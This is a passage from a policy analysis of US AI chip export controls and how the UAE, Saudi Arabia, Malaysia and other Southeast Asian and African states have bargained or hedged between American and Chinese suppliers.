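On the day it dropped the caps, the Bureau tried to make China's offer less attractive by issuing guidance on three Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, that applied to users everywhere. It reasoned that Huawei had probably developed or produced these chips with American software or technology obtained unlawfully. Under General Prohibition 10, anyone who knowingly deals in goods involved in a breach of the export rules can also be breaking the law, even if they are not American and have never bought anything from the United States.

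Lawyers differed in how certain they were about the guidance. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) told clients that nobody, American or foreign, could use, sell or export the three chips, and that this probably applied to comparable Chinese chips too. O'Melveny wrote that using them was likely a violation. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* described an updated version of the guidance, which treated such chips as presumptively restricted and advised buyers to check whether Huawei had permission to give its production technology to the factory that made the chip, and whether the factory had permission to send the finished chip back.

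A Brazilian or Egyptian ministry could hardly check either, so it would have to take Huawei's word or accept a legal risk of unknown size.

This is the kind of extra punishment that lowers R, the value of the rival's offer in the earlier model. It works only if buyers expect Washington to act, and Washington is not publicly known to have punished any foreign government for using an Ascend chip. Egypt, Malaysia and Brazil considered or negotiated Huawei purchases in 2026 despite the guidance. The guidance may have deterred companies more than governments, since a bank or cloud provider with American customers has more to fear from a violation. But such companies already had little reason to want Ascend chips, so it would be hard to credit the guidance if they stayed away.

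### From caps to packages and licences

In July 2025 President Trump signed three orders to accompany his AI Action Plan, including one on exporting the American AI "technology stack" (Arnold & Porter, *America's AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan told the Commerce and State Departments to work with industry on complete packages of hardware, models, software, applications and standards for friends and allies, according to *White House Shares Action Plan for AI Golden Age*. In October the Commerce Department asked for comments on the resulting American AI Exports Program and received 238, according to the Federal Register (2025).

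The export programme is meant to attract countries by improving what American suppliers offer, whereas the Diffusion Rule relied on making neutrality less attractive. A better offer should also appeal to countries that would never have reached their caps. A small country may be allowed to buy enough chips but lack the engineers to turn them into a useful system. A complete package could solve that, but it could also make the country dependent on American suppliers for every part of the system. A government hedging between blocs would probably prefer to choose the parts separately.

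The smuggling problem that prompted the caps remained. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned in May 2025 that if Washington returned to restricting one suspect region at a time, smugglers would move on, perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America, and each move would lead to new controls. The November 2026 rule, which added four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, fits that forecast fairly well. However, there is no published evidence of smuggling through Brazil, so the forecast may have been right only about the controls.

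The November rule took effect three days after its release, so the five governments had no time to campaign against it first. They can still object, because the Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

Brazil now has less assured access to chips than it would have had under the caps. The Diffusion Rule gave it a published quota and a stated way to double it, whereas the November rule gives Brazilian-owned buyers no national quota they can count on. The UAE, by contrast, negotiated its own exemption in July 2026. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had doubted that Washington had enough officials to negotiate dozens of such deals well. A country without the UAE's money or diplomatic weight may wait a long time for a similar exemption.

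## How have the Gulf states used their choice of suppliers?

The UAE won its exemption in July 2026 after almost five years of argument with Washington about Chinese technology. In 2021 the Emirati government refused American conditions on buying a fighter jet. By 2025 it had accepted conditions on AI chips, reportedly including a promise to cut its AI ties with China. Saudi Arabia won its first large chip approval on the same day as the UAE, apparently without breaking with China as fully.

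### Huawei networks and the F-35

President Trump pushed through a $23 billion arms package for the UAE in his first term. It included the F-35, the most advanced fighter the United States exports, and many saw it as a reward for recognising Israel, according to AFP's *UAE protests 'onerous' Biden conditions for jet-fighters* (2021). The Biden administration reviewed the package and said in April 2021 that the sale would go ahead. But American officials worried that China could spy on the aircraft through the Huawei equipment in the UAE's 5G networks. They tried to attach security requirements to the sale, according to C4ISRNET's *F-35 fighters, 5G networks, and how the UAE is trying to balance*. They also pressed the UAE to reduce its ties with China, according to *Three Broken Teacups*, an article on the US Air Force's Air University site.

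The UAE suspended the F-35 talks in December 2021. Its officials objected to technical requirements and to limits on how the UAE could operate the aircraft, according to the Washington Institute's *Unpacking UAE F-35 Negotiations*. The UAE kept working with Huawei and bought Rafale fighters from France. The Soufan Center's *UAE Balks at F-35 Purchase as Chinese Influence in Gulf Looms Large* (2021) interpreted the Rafale purchase as an attempt to make Washington drop its remaining conditions.

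*Emirati F-35 prospects languish amid high-stakes Chinese, US courting* (Gosselin-Malo, 2024) reported that the UAE sent defence officials to both Beijing and Washington within a few weeks in April 2024. If the aim was to secure F-35s, it failed, as no sale is known to have followed. In October 2026 the UAE made another deal with France, this time over a newer version of the Rafale (Rahman and Rose, 2026, *UAE and France deepen defence ties with Rafale F5 fighter-jet deal*). In September 2026 the Trump administration had cleared F-35s for Saudi Arabia, though Congress still had to approve the sale (The National, 2026, *Trump administration clears way for sale of F-35 fighter jets*).

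Washington could not make the UAE give up Huawei because the UAE could manage without the F-35. The Rafale is less advanced but still a good aircraft, and buying it did not require the UAE to rebuild its mobile networks.

### G42 chooses a side

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the country's main AI company. In 2023 G42 was using Huawei equipment and held shares in Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance. American officials feared that American technology could reach China through G42, and pressed it to end these ties. In November 2023 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips going to the UAE, so American officials could also stop the company from growing by refusing licences.

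The next month G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In February 2024 he said G42 had sold its Chinese investments. Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that is also part of Sheikh Tahnoon's business empire, reportedly took over the fund that had held them, so some of the shares may have remained under Emirati ownership.

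Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies signed an assurance agreement worked out with the American and Emirati governments. G42 promised to follow American trade and security rules, and Microsoft could impose financial penalties for a breach, enforceable through arbitration in London. The full text is not public. Microsoft had good reason to enforce the agreement, since its export licences depended on Washington's trust, but it was also overseeing a company in which it had just invested.

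### A campus and a long wait for chips

In May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi, the United States and the UAE reached the broad AI agreement that the Biden administration had failed to get. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) describes a one-gigawatt data centre, part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, that would meet American security standards. The ministry's summary does not mention China, but according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips, and to invest in American data centres belonging to Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

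Progress was slow. The US and UAE governments had said they would set up a working group within 30 days, but it first met on 26 March 2026, according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026). G42 did not get a large chip approval until 19 November 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce, in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, authorised it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Hawkins reported in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that people familiar with the approval would not give details.

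By CSIS's conversion, 35,000 GB300s is more than two and a half times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole country over three years, but it is very little for a five-gigawatt campus. The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* gives an estimate by the analyst firm TrendForce that a server with 72 of these chips uses about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, 35,000 chips need about 68 megawatts, a third of the campus's 200-megawatt first stage and less than 1.5% of its full capacity. American partners could bring in more chips under their own licences, but G42 had to keep Washington satisfied to grow.

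The UAE's ambassador to the United States, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced in May 2026 that the first batch of Nvidia's advanced AI chips had arrived. Microsoft was already installing Nvidia chips in its own Emirati data centres. "We are not hedging, we are not diversifying," Al Otaiba said, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026).

### An exemption that runs out

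In late February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. The UAE supported the American campaign, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cited this support as a reason for the July exemption. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years and went directly to the White House after the war began. They pointed to India, which had won better trade treatment after becoming a major American defence partner.

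The rule in the Federal Register covers Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries also qualify, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are on the list only until 6 April 2027, and will have to apply again if they have not become American companies by then. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) explains that every end user of the chips, not just the buyer, must be on the approved list.

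G42, the UAE's leading AI company, reportedly plans to meet the deadline by selling most of its shares to American investors. It was first asked to remove its Chinese equipment and must now, in effect, become an American company. The sale would make a return to Chinese suppliers much less likely. It would also expose G42 more directly to decisions in Washington, although the UAE government's own access to chips does not depend on who owns the company.

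### Saudi Arabia's looser arrangement

Humain, the Saudi government's AI company, started out in May 2025 with plans to install up to 500 megawatts of Nvidia systems and up to 500 megawatts of AMD systems over five years, beginning with 18,000 Nvidia GB300s, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. It also signed a $5 billion agreement with Amazon's cloud business.

Humain received the same approval as G42 in November 2025, for up to 35,000 GB300s and subject to the same kind of unpublished conditions. This was about 6% of the 600,000 Nvidia chips it had said earlier that day it planned to buy (Hancock, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, 2026). The first chips arrived by the end of December (Saudi Gazette, *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips*, 2025), more than four months before the UAE announced its own first batch. In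 October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 more processors, with larger deployments from the middle of 2027. The July exemption did not cover Saudi Arabia, which still needs licences.

Other Saudi companies have closer links with China. Alibaba's cloud business has run a joint venture with the telecoms company STC since 2022, and Huawei opened a cloud centre in Riyadh in 2023. The state oil company, Aramco, invested in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu through a venture fund in 2024, and said in early 2025 that it was running DeepSeek's model in its own data centre. The conditions on Humain's chips may prevent Chinese companies from accessing them, but there is no public sign that the conditions require STC or Aramco to end these arrangements.

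| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| What Washington withheld | F-35s, when the UAE refused its conditions; advanced chips without a licence from November 2023 | Advanced chips without a licence from November 2023 |
| What Washington promised | Support for a five-gigawatt campus; up to 35,000 GB300s for G42; licence-free chips for approved users from July 2026 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain; F-35s, if Congress agrees |
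| What the Gulf state or its company promised | To cut AI ties with China, by Reuters' account; security and reporting rules; $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States | Security and reporting rules for Humain; large investments in the United States |
| What arrived | First batch announced in May 2026; first 200 megawatts due by the end of the year | First chips in December 2025 |
| Chinese ties that ended | G42's investments; its Chinese hardware, which it promised to phase out | No major one publicly known |
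| Chinese ties not known to have ended | Huawei equipment in mobile networks | Alibaba and Huawei cloud services; Aramco's use of DeepSeek and its stake in Zhipu |

### Denial, supply or bargaining?

The UAE's behaviour supports the view that denial works as leverage. It rejected limits on its Chinese ties in 2021 but accepted some once it needed AI chips, for which it had no substitute comparable to the French Rafale fighter. G42 also announced its break with Chinese hardware only a month after the licence requirement took effect. But the demand tied to chips was smaller, because replacing one company's servers is much easier than replacing the equipment in a national mobile network. The UAE is not known to have replaced that network equipment in return for chips either.

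Withholding chips did not by itself produce the wider agreement. The licence requirement was in force for the last 14 months of the Biden administration with no such agreement, and the UAE signed when Trump offered a campus on a scale it wanted. Other things changed with the president, including how much US officials worried about the risks, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it suggests that withholding chips got G42 to drop Chinese suppliers, while the promise of supply persuaded the Emirati government to make a commitment of its own. The UAE then waited a year for its first batch of chips without publicly turning to China, more likely because it lacked a good substitute than because it was satisfied with the deal.

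A third possibility is that the Gulf states used the option of buying from China to get better terms. That option does not seem to have been the UAE's main source of bargaining power, because its terms improved as G42 gave the option up. By July 2026 the UAE had other things to offer, above all military help and money.

G42's Chinese ties may also have given it bargaining power earlier. American officials wanted Huawei out of G42, so it could offer a concession that a company with no Chinese equipment could not. If other governments conclude that they can later give up a Huawei contract in exchange for American chips and investment, the policy gives them a reason to sign one. The Saudi case suggests the same, since Humain got an approval as large as G42's although Saudi Arabia had publicly given up less.

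### Objections to the deals

Mattone (2026) reported in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that critics of the July rule fear Chinese customers could rent the UAE's computing power. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in the Wall Street Journal that being a good partner against Iran does not show that a state can keep a data centre secure. According to Combs (2026) in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary inaccurate, and the company maintains that the decision will strengthen AI security.

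In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would let American officials check that nobody was using its clusters improperly. Two months later G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). On 1 July the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington wrote in *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (Almheiri, 2026) that the system already gave American partners continuous and verifiable visibility over the chips. G42 may have built it quickly, or the attaché may have described a plan as if it were finished.

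The November 2026 rule on remote access partly addresses the concern about renting, because it also covers data centres in Abu Dhabi. Customers can still rent below its threshold, and applying the rule depends on finding out who the customer really is.

Some objections concern a possible conflict of interest rather than China. The Commerce Department said in July that it would look favourably on chip applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investor. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company linked to Trump's family for a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted the commerce secretary to testify about the rule, and the White House denied any conflict of interest. If the critics are right, the exemption is poor evidence about the effects of withholding technology, because the UAE would have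 won it through a private connection and not by meeting conditions that another country could also meet.

Iran created a danger that neither side had planned for. Its attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April its armed forces threatened the Stargate site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. Reuters' sources expect the first stage of the site to continue with better protection and the rest of the campus to be spread across the country. G42 says work is going as planned. Joining the American side therefore exposed the UAE to a risk that the earlier model leaves out, since the data centres became targets partly because they were American.

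Congress could still make supply less certain. Hancock reported that after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, leading members of both parties pushed to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thought the existing contracts were safe because they are based on agreements between governments.

### What other countries lack

Few outsiders could afford to copy the UAE. It has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, more than twice its annual economic output. Pledges of this size are hard to check and may never be met in full, but the first gigawatt of the campus alone is expected to cost $30 billion, well over a hundred times the price of the supercomputer that Brazil wants.

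The Gulf states can also offer energy. According to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), the Abu Dhabi campus at full size could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. That is a heavy burden even for the UAE, but a government with gas, land and money can plan for it. American companies that struggle to find electricity at home also want these projects approved, so the UAE had allies in Washington that a country with a weak grid would not have.

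Military ties gave each side something to bargain with. The UAE needs American protection from Iran, and Washington needs bases and support in the Gulf. In July the two countries also set up a joint task force on military uses of AI (Combs, 2026, *UAE and US to develop AI military applications*). These ties do not guarantee compliance, since the UAE depended on American protection when it bought Chinese drones and when it kept Huawei and gave up the F-35. But they gave Washington a reason to make an exception for the UAE, and it has no such reason for Brazil.

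The UAE could also keep its side of the bargain unusually easily, because Sheikh Tahnoon, the president's national security adviser, controls the company that had to drop its Chinese suppliers. Most governments would have to persuade private companies, a parliament or the next government to keep the same promise.

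## How have Southeast Asian and African states responded?

Unlike the UAE, Malaysia has not chosen between American and Chinese suppliers. Many of its data centres run American chips for Chinese customers, and since November 2026 much of that business has needed US government licences. Kenya and Nigeria can buy the same chips without a licence, but they have little money or electricity to spare for them.

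### What counts as hedging

In *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement*, the Malaysian political scientist Kuik Cheng-Chwee describes a hedging state as one that says publicly it is not taking sides, builds ties with as many partners as it can, and follows policies that partly cancel each other out. It might defer to China on one issue and defy it on another, so that it has a fallback if a relationship goes wrong. Kuik contrasts hedging with two kinds of alignment. A state that "balances" sides fully with one power against another, mainly by military means, while one that "bandwagons" defers to a power for profit or safety.

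Governments that hedge, or insure themselves against a partner, rarely say so, because the word sounds two-faced and saying so would tell the partner they don't trust it. Researchers must therefore infer hedging from what a government does, which makes it easy to see hedging everywhere. Lim and Cooper, in *Reassessing hedging*, object to counting activities that require no sacrifice from a state and force no trade-off in its security choices.

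The distinction between doing business, hedging and aligning matters for AI chips. A country that leases land to both Microsoft and ByteDance is doing business as long as neither Washington nor Beijing objects. It is hedging if it keeps a second supplier that is worse or more expensive than the first, or if it keeps one despite threats of punishment from the first supplier's government. It has aligned if it gives up the second supplier and could not easily go back, as Abu Dhabi's G42 has done.

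Malaysia calls its position "equidistant", but Kuik points out in *Explaining Hedging* that this has never meant being equally close to the United States and China. Its defence partnership with the United States is much closer than the one with China, while its diplomatic and development ties with China are more varied.

### American chips for Chinese tenants

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment in data centres since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Much of it went to Johor, the state next to Singapore. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of all the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion). The country's 117 data-centre projects could need up to 23,500 megawatts of power.

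Part of Southeast Asia's appeal was that its governments claimed to be neutral. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes the region as a meeting place for American computing and Chinese demand. This arrangement was mostly legal until November 2026, because Malaysia could buy Nvidia chips without a licence and the rules on renting them to Chinese companies were loose.

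Nobody publishes figures on how much data center capacity in the region serves Chinese companies. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32% of working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China through known owners and tenants. In Malaysia and Thailand, the share is more than 45%. The four-country share could be as high as 63% if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. She also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented capacity abroad makes up 23% of China's computing power in 2026. Two-thirds of the demand for this capacity is in Southeast Asia, so Chinese companies may get about 15% of their computing power there.

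Huawei could not save this business by selling Malaysia its own chips, because the Chinese tenants came for Nvidia hardware they could not get at home. Companies content with Huawei's Ascend chips can use them in China. Huawei also makes far too few chips. A tenth of the 23,500 megawatts, if filled with H100s, would hold nearly twice the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

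### A Huawei system announced and disowned

On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said that the country would be the first to run Huawei's Ascend servers "at national scale". Malaysia would install 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025). Developing Telecoms reported that the first system, part of a cloud run by the Malaysian company Skyvast, used only eight Ascend chips and offered a DeepSeek model.

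Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei a day later without giving a reason, just after David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had drawn attention to the project. The trade ministry then described the project as a private initiative outside any government programme or intergovernmental agreement, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025). Kamil (2025), in *Full-Stack AI Infrastructure Not A Government Initiative, Says MITI*, added that no Ascend chips had been sold in Malaysia. This is consistent with Teo's eight chips if Huawei or Skyvast had brought them in for a demonstration.

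A shortage of American chips probably didn't prompt the announcement, because Washington had dropped its planned caps six days earlier and Malaysian companies could buy as many Nvidia chips as they could pay for. Skyvast and Huawei had presumably made their plans while the caps were still due to take effect, so the caps may have played some part. But Teo presented the system as a step toward "sovereign" AI, which a country might want no matter how many American chips it could buy.

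American pressure explains the retraction better. On the day it dropped the caps, the Bureau of Industry and Security had warned buyers everywhere that using Ascend chips could break US law. Fortune (2025) suggested that buyers might soon have to choose between Nvidia and Huawei. Malaysia's government disowned one project without choosing between the two, and in the same statement reaffirmed its "sovereign right" to set its own policies, according to The Vibes.

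### Permits for chips that leave the country

In July 2025, Washington was reportedly considering limits on AI chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand because of smuggling. About a week later, Malaysia introduced its own controls (Chee, 2025, *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control*). Anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips or moving them through the country would have to get a permit and give 30 days' notice. The trade ministry said it was closing "regulatory gaps" while it considered adding the chips to its permanent list of controlled goods (Free Malaysia Today, 2025, *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips*).

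The legal basis was a clause meant for goods that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The rule is broader than the announcement but less strict. It covers advanced chips from any country, but an exporter first submits an assessment form if a shipment might involve a restricted activity, and officials then decide whether the shipment needs a permit (Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*). Malaysia told the World Trade Organization in July 2026 that the rule was in force (WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026)).

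Malaysia's permit rule looks like one of the early concessions that Drezner expected from a target facing a believable threat. Washington had refused Malaysia nothing, yet the government took on a new duty. It gave up little by doing so, because the permit applies to chips that leave Malaysia and not to chips that stay there while Chinese companies rent them, which was the larger and more profitable business. The rule also served the country's own interests, since a smuggling scandal could have cut off Malaysia's supply of Nvidia chips.

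The concession protected Malaysia for only sixteen months before the licence rule of November 2026 covered it despite the concession. Other governments may conclude that policing smugglers for Washington gains them little. American officials could answer that Malaysia's rule did not cover renting, and that investigators were still finding suspected smuggling.

### A trade agreement that neither side has settled

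Malaysia made a broader promise in October 2025, when it signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States. The US trade office's summary, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, lists cooperation on export controls and investment security, and action against unfair trade policies of third countries. In return, the United States set its tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19% and removed it from 1,711 categories, which made up about 12% of Malaysia's exports to the United States, according to Fulcrum, a Southeast Asian commentary site.

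The agreement was unpopular in Malaysia, partly because of promises in it that affected the country's relations with others, and Malaysia did not ratify it. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the tariffs did not allow the president to impose them so broadly. Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* argues that the ruling removed the whole deal's legal basis. Malaysia's new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, agreed, saying on 15 March that the pact was "null and void" and not just on hold, according to The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026).

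Malaysia did not suffer much at first. Its trade with the United States rose 10.1% in the first four months of the year, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). But Washington was preparing new tariffs under other laws, and by July Johari was promising to consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify the pact he had called void (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026).

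On 25 November the US trade office proposed additional tariffs of up to 18% on Malaysian goods, and said it might raise them to 25% if it was dissatisfied with the consultations and Malaysia's commitments under the agreement. Johari replied that Malaysia should keep the 19% ceiling because it was one of the first countries to sign, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). He has until the first quarter of 2027 to negotiate.

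So Malaysia's most formal commitment on export controls has depended on tariffs. The government lost interest in the agreement when a court struck down the tariffs, and invoked it again when new ones were coming. In terms of the earlier model, Washington was using restricted access to its consumers as an extra penalty, much as it had once threatened South Korea's financing for reactors. But the export-control clause was one of many in the pact, so the dispute over ratification is weak evidence of how much Malaysia objected to that clause.

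### What Malaysia did when the threat became real

Malaysia's investors reacted to the new American rule before its release on 15 November. By 13 November, banks had paused about half of the financing deals for planned data centres (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). A day earlier, Johari had said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026).

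Johari told operators on 18 November to comply with the American rule. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he also asked Washington to explain it and said Malaysia was investigating alleged re-exports. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, and six related firms. In response, Malaysia's investment agency told data centres not to host the seven firms, lease them space or provide them with services.

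Malaysia's government had trouble doing more because it did not know who owned the chips. In December it asked the US government for the names of the companies importing them because it lacked proper records, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The 2025 permit rule had covered only chips leaving the country.

Malaysia had once ignored who rented its data centres. A law that let officials monitor chips would be a much greater change than the permit rule and would produce the kind of record that an agreement limiting AI development would need. The proposal is fairly good evidence that the threat of losing chips can win cooperation. But the government was only considering the law, and officials who answer to a Malaysian minister would collect the information. Letting in foreign inspectors would be a further step.

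The rule will probably also tie Malaysia's data centres more closely to the United States, whatever the government decides. Buyers headquartered in the United States don't need a licence, and Garcia Herrero expects owners linked to China to lose the most. Two of these owners, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35% of the capacity of the ten largest operators in the region. She suggests watching whether American cloud companies take over the space that Chinese tenants leave. If they do, Malaysia's data centre industry could become mostly American without the country joining any bloc or agreement.

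The losses blamed on the American rule may include data centres that would never have been finished anyway. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He said operators had reserved more electricity than they were sure to need in order to lock in the price.

### The other half of the hedge

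Malaysia's private data centres depended on American chips, but its government was considering Chinese ones for a national AI system. In September 2026 it was leaning toward Huawei for the project, which would cost 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million), despite strong opposition from the Trump administration, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Wang reported that the chip under evaluation was the Ascend 910C. The stated purpose was to keep national data under Malaysian control.

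As in Brazil, the interest in Chinese suppliers predates the licence rule, so the rule cannot have caused it, though it may still determine the choice of supplier. Earlier threats may have contributed, since the caps that Washington planned and dropped in 2025 gave Malaysia reason to want one system that no American official could stop.

The national system would cost less than 2% of the data-centre investment approved in Malaysia in nine months. This is what we would expect if, as Kuik argues in *Assessing Hedging in Trump 2.0*, neutrality has become harder for Malaysia but remains possible, partly because it can offset a concession in one sector with independence in another. Malaysia helps enforce American rules where most of the money is, and keeps a Chinese option where the sums are small and control matters most to it. Buying Ascend chips against American warnings would also meet Lim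 and Cooper's stricter test, unlike leasing land to both sides, because it would carry a real risk.

### Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam

Indonesian companies have also worked with both sides. The telecoms company Indosat announced a $200 million AI centre with Nvidia in 2024. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for use by a Shanghai company, INF Tech, which was legal at the time. By the conversions used earlier, those chips provide about seven times the computing power that a data centre may now provide to Chinese companies before its suppliers need a licence. The deal depended on both an American supplier and a Chinese customer.

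Thailand relies on Chinese tenants about as much as Malaysia does. In January 2025 its investment board approved a $3.8 billion data-hosting project by TikTok, and Amazon opened a group of data centres there. Huawei began offering cloud services from Thailand in 2018, long before any American rule restricted the country's chip supply.

Vietnam is a better test of whether licences alone drive countries to China, because it has been subject to the chip licence since November 2023, three years longer than its neighbours, and so would be expected to move first. Instead, its largest technology company, FPT, announced a $200 million "AI factory" with Nvidia in April 2024, and that December the government signed an agreement with Nvidia to set up a research centre. Vietnam had also kept Huawei out of its first 5G networks.

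Vietnam has a territorial dispute with China, however, which makes Chinese technology less attractive to it than to Malaysia. A licence requirement is also much milder than a refusal. In 2025, as relations with Washington worsened over tariffs, Vietnamese telecoms companies gave some small 5G contracts to Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE. Vietnam did therefore move a little toward Chinese suppliers, but this happened two years after the chip licence requirement took effect and in a sector it didn't cover.

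Kuik (2026) concludes in *Theorizing Hedging* that outside pressures largely explain when a state starts or stops hedging, while domestic conditions explain how it hedges. The chip rules have not yet stopped any of these four countries from hedging. They have mostly changed how attractive particular Chinese deals are.

Opinion in the region has been just as hard to move. The ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore surveys officials, academics and businesspeople in Southeast Asia every year. In 2024, 50.5% said the region should side with China if forced to choose. In 2025, 52.3% preferred the United States, even though the survey ran in the weeks around Washington's announcement of the chip caps. Only 8% of respondents in 2024 thought the region had to pick a side in the rivalry.

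Prior infrastructure and commercial demand explain most of Southeast Asia's choices. American and Chinese companies were both there before the controls applied to these countries, and the data centres needed American chips and Chinese customers. American threats have changed how strictly Malaysia polices its data centres. There is no good evidence that these threats have pushed any of these states to a Chinese supplier, although Malaysia's decision on its national system could provide some.

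### Africa's shortage is mostly not a legal one

The American licence requirement applies to Egypt and to African countries under a US arms embargo, such as Libya and Sudan. It does not apply to Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa, and none of the five countries that Morrison Foerster lists as additions in November 2026 is in Africa. American law is therefore not the reason most African buyers who lack advanced chips go without them.

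African countries go without AI chips because the chips are expensive and suppliers expect few customers. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but, by most estimates, less than 1% of its data-centre capacity. In 2024 the UN Development Programme estimated that 5% of African AI specialists had enough computing power for their work. In March 2025 the African company Cassava Technologies announced one of the continent's largest AI projects, with 3,000 Nvidia chips for South Africa and another 9,000 for Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria over several years. The export limits in the AI Diffusion Rule would still have let a single middle-group country buy four times as many chips as Cassava planned for all five countries.

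In many places, lack of electricity is a bigger obstacle than export law. About 600 million Africans have no electricity at home. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion investment in Kenya that included a geothermal-powered data centre, which was to start at 100 megawatts and eventually grow to a gigawatt. Kenya's grid supplied about 2.3 gigawatts at its busiest in 2025, so the full site would have used more than 40% of that peak. Kenya would need new power stations and the money to build them.

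### Huawei was there first

Huawei was also strong in Africa before the chip controls. It is commonly estimated to have built about 70% of the continent's 4G mobile networks. In 2019 Kenya signed a deal worth about $170 million, with a Chinese loan, for Huawei to build a data centre and other digital services at Konza, a planned technology city. In 2021 Senegal's president ordered government data moved to a new national data centre that Huawei had equipped and China had financed. No American company offered a comparable package of equipment and cheap credit.

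Huawei could have an advantage in selling AI chips to governments that bought its networks, because its engineers and sales staff already work with their ministries. But the advantage has been limited so far, because African governments that bought Chinese networks have usually stayed open to American offers. Kenya hired Huawei to build Konza and welcomed Microsoft and G42 five years later. In South Africa, Huawei and Microsoft both opened cloud data centres in 2019, and Amazon followed in 2020.

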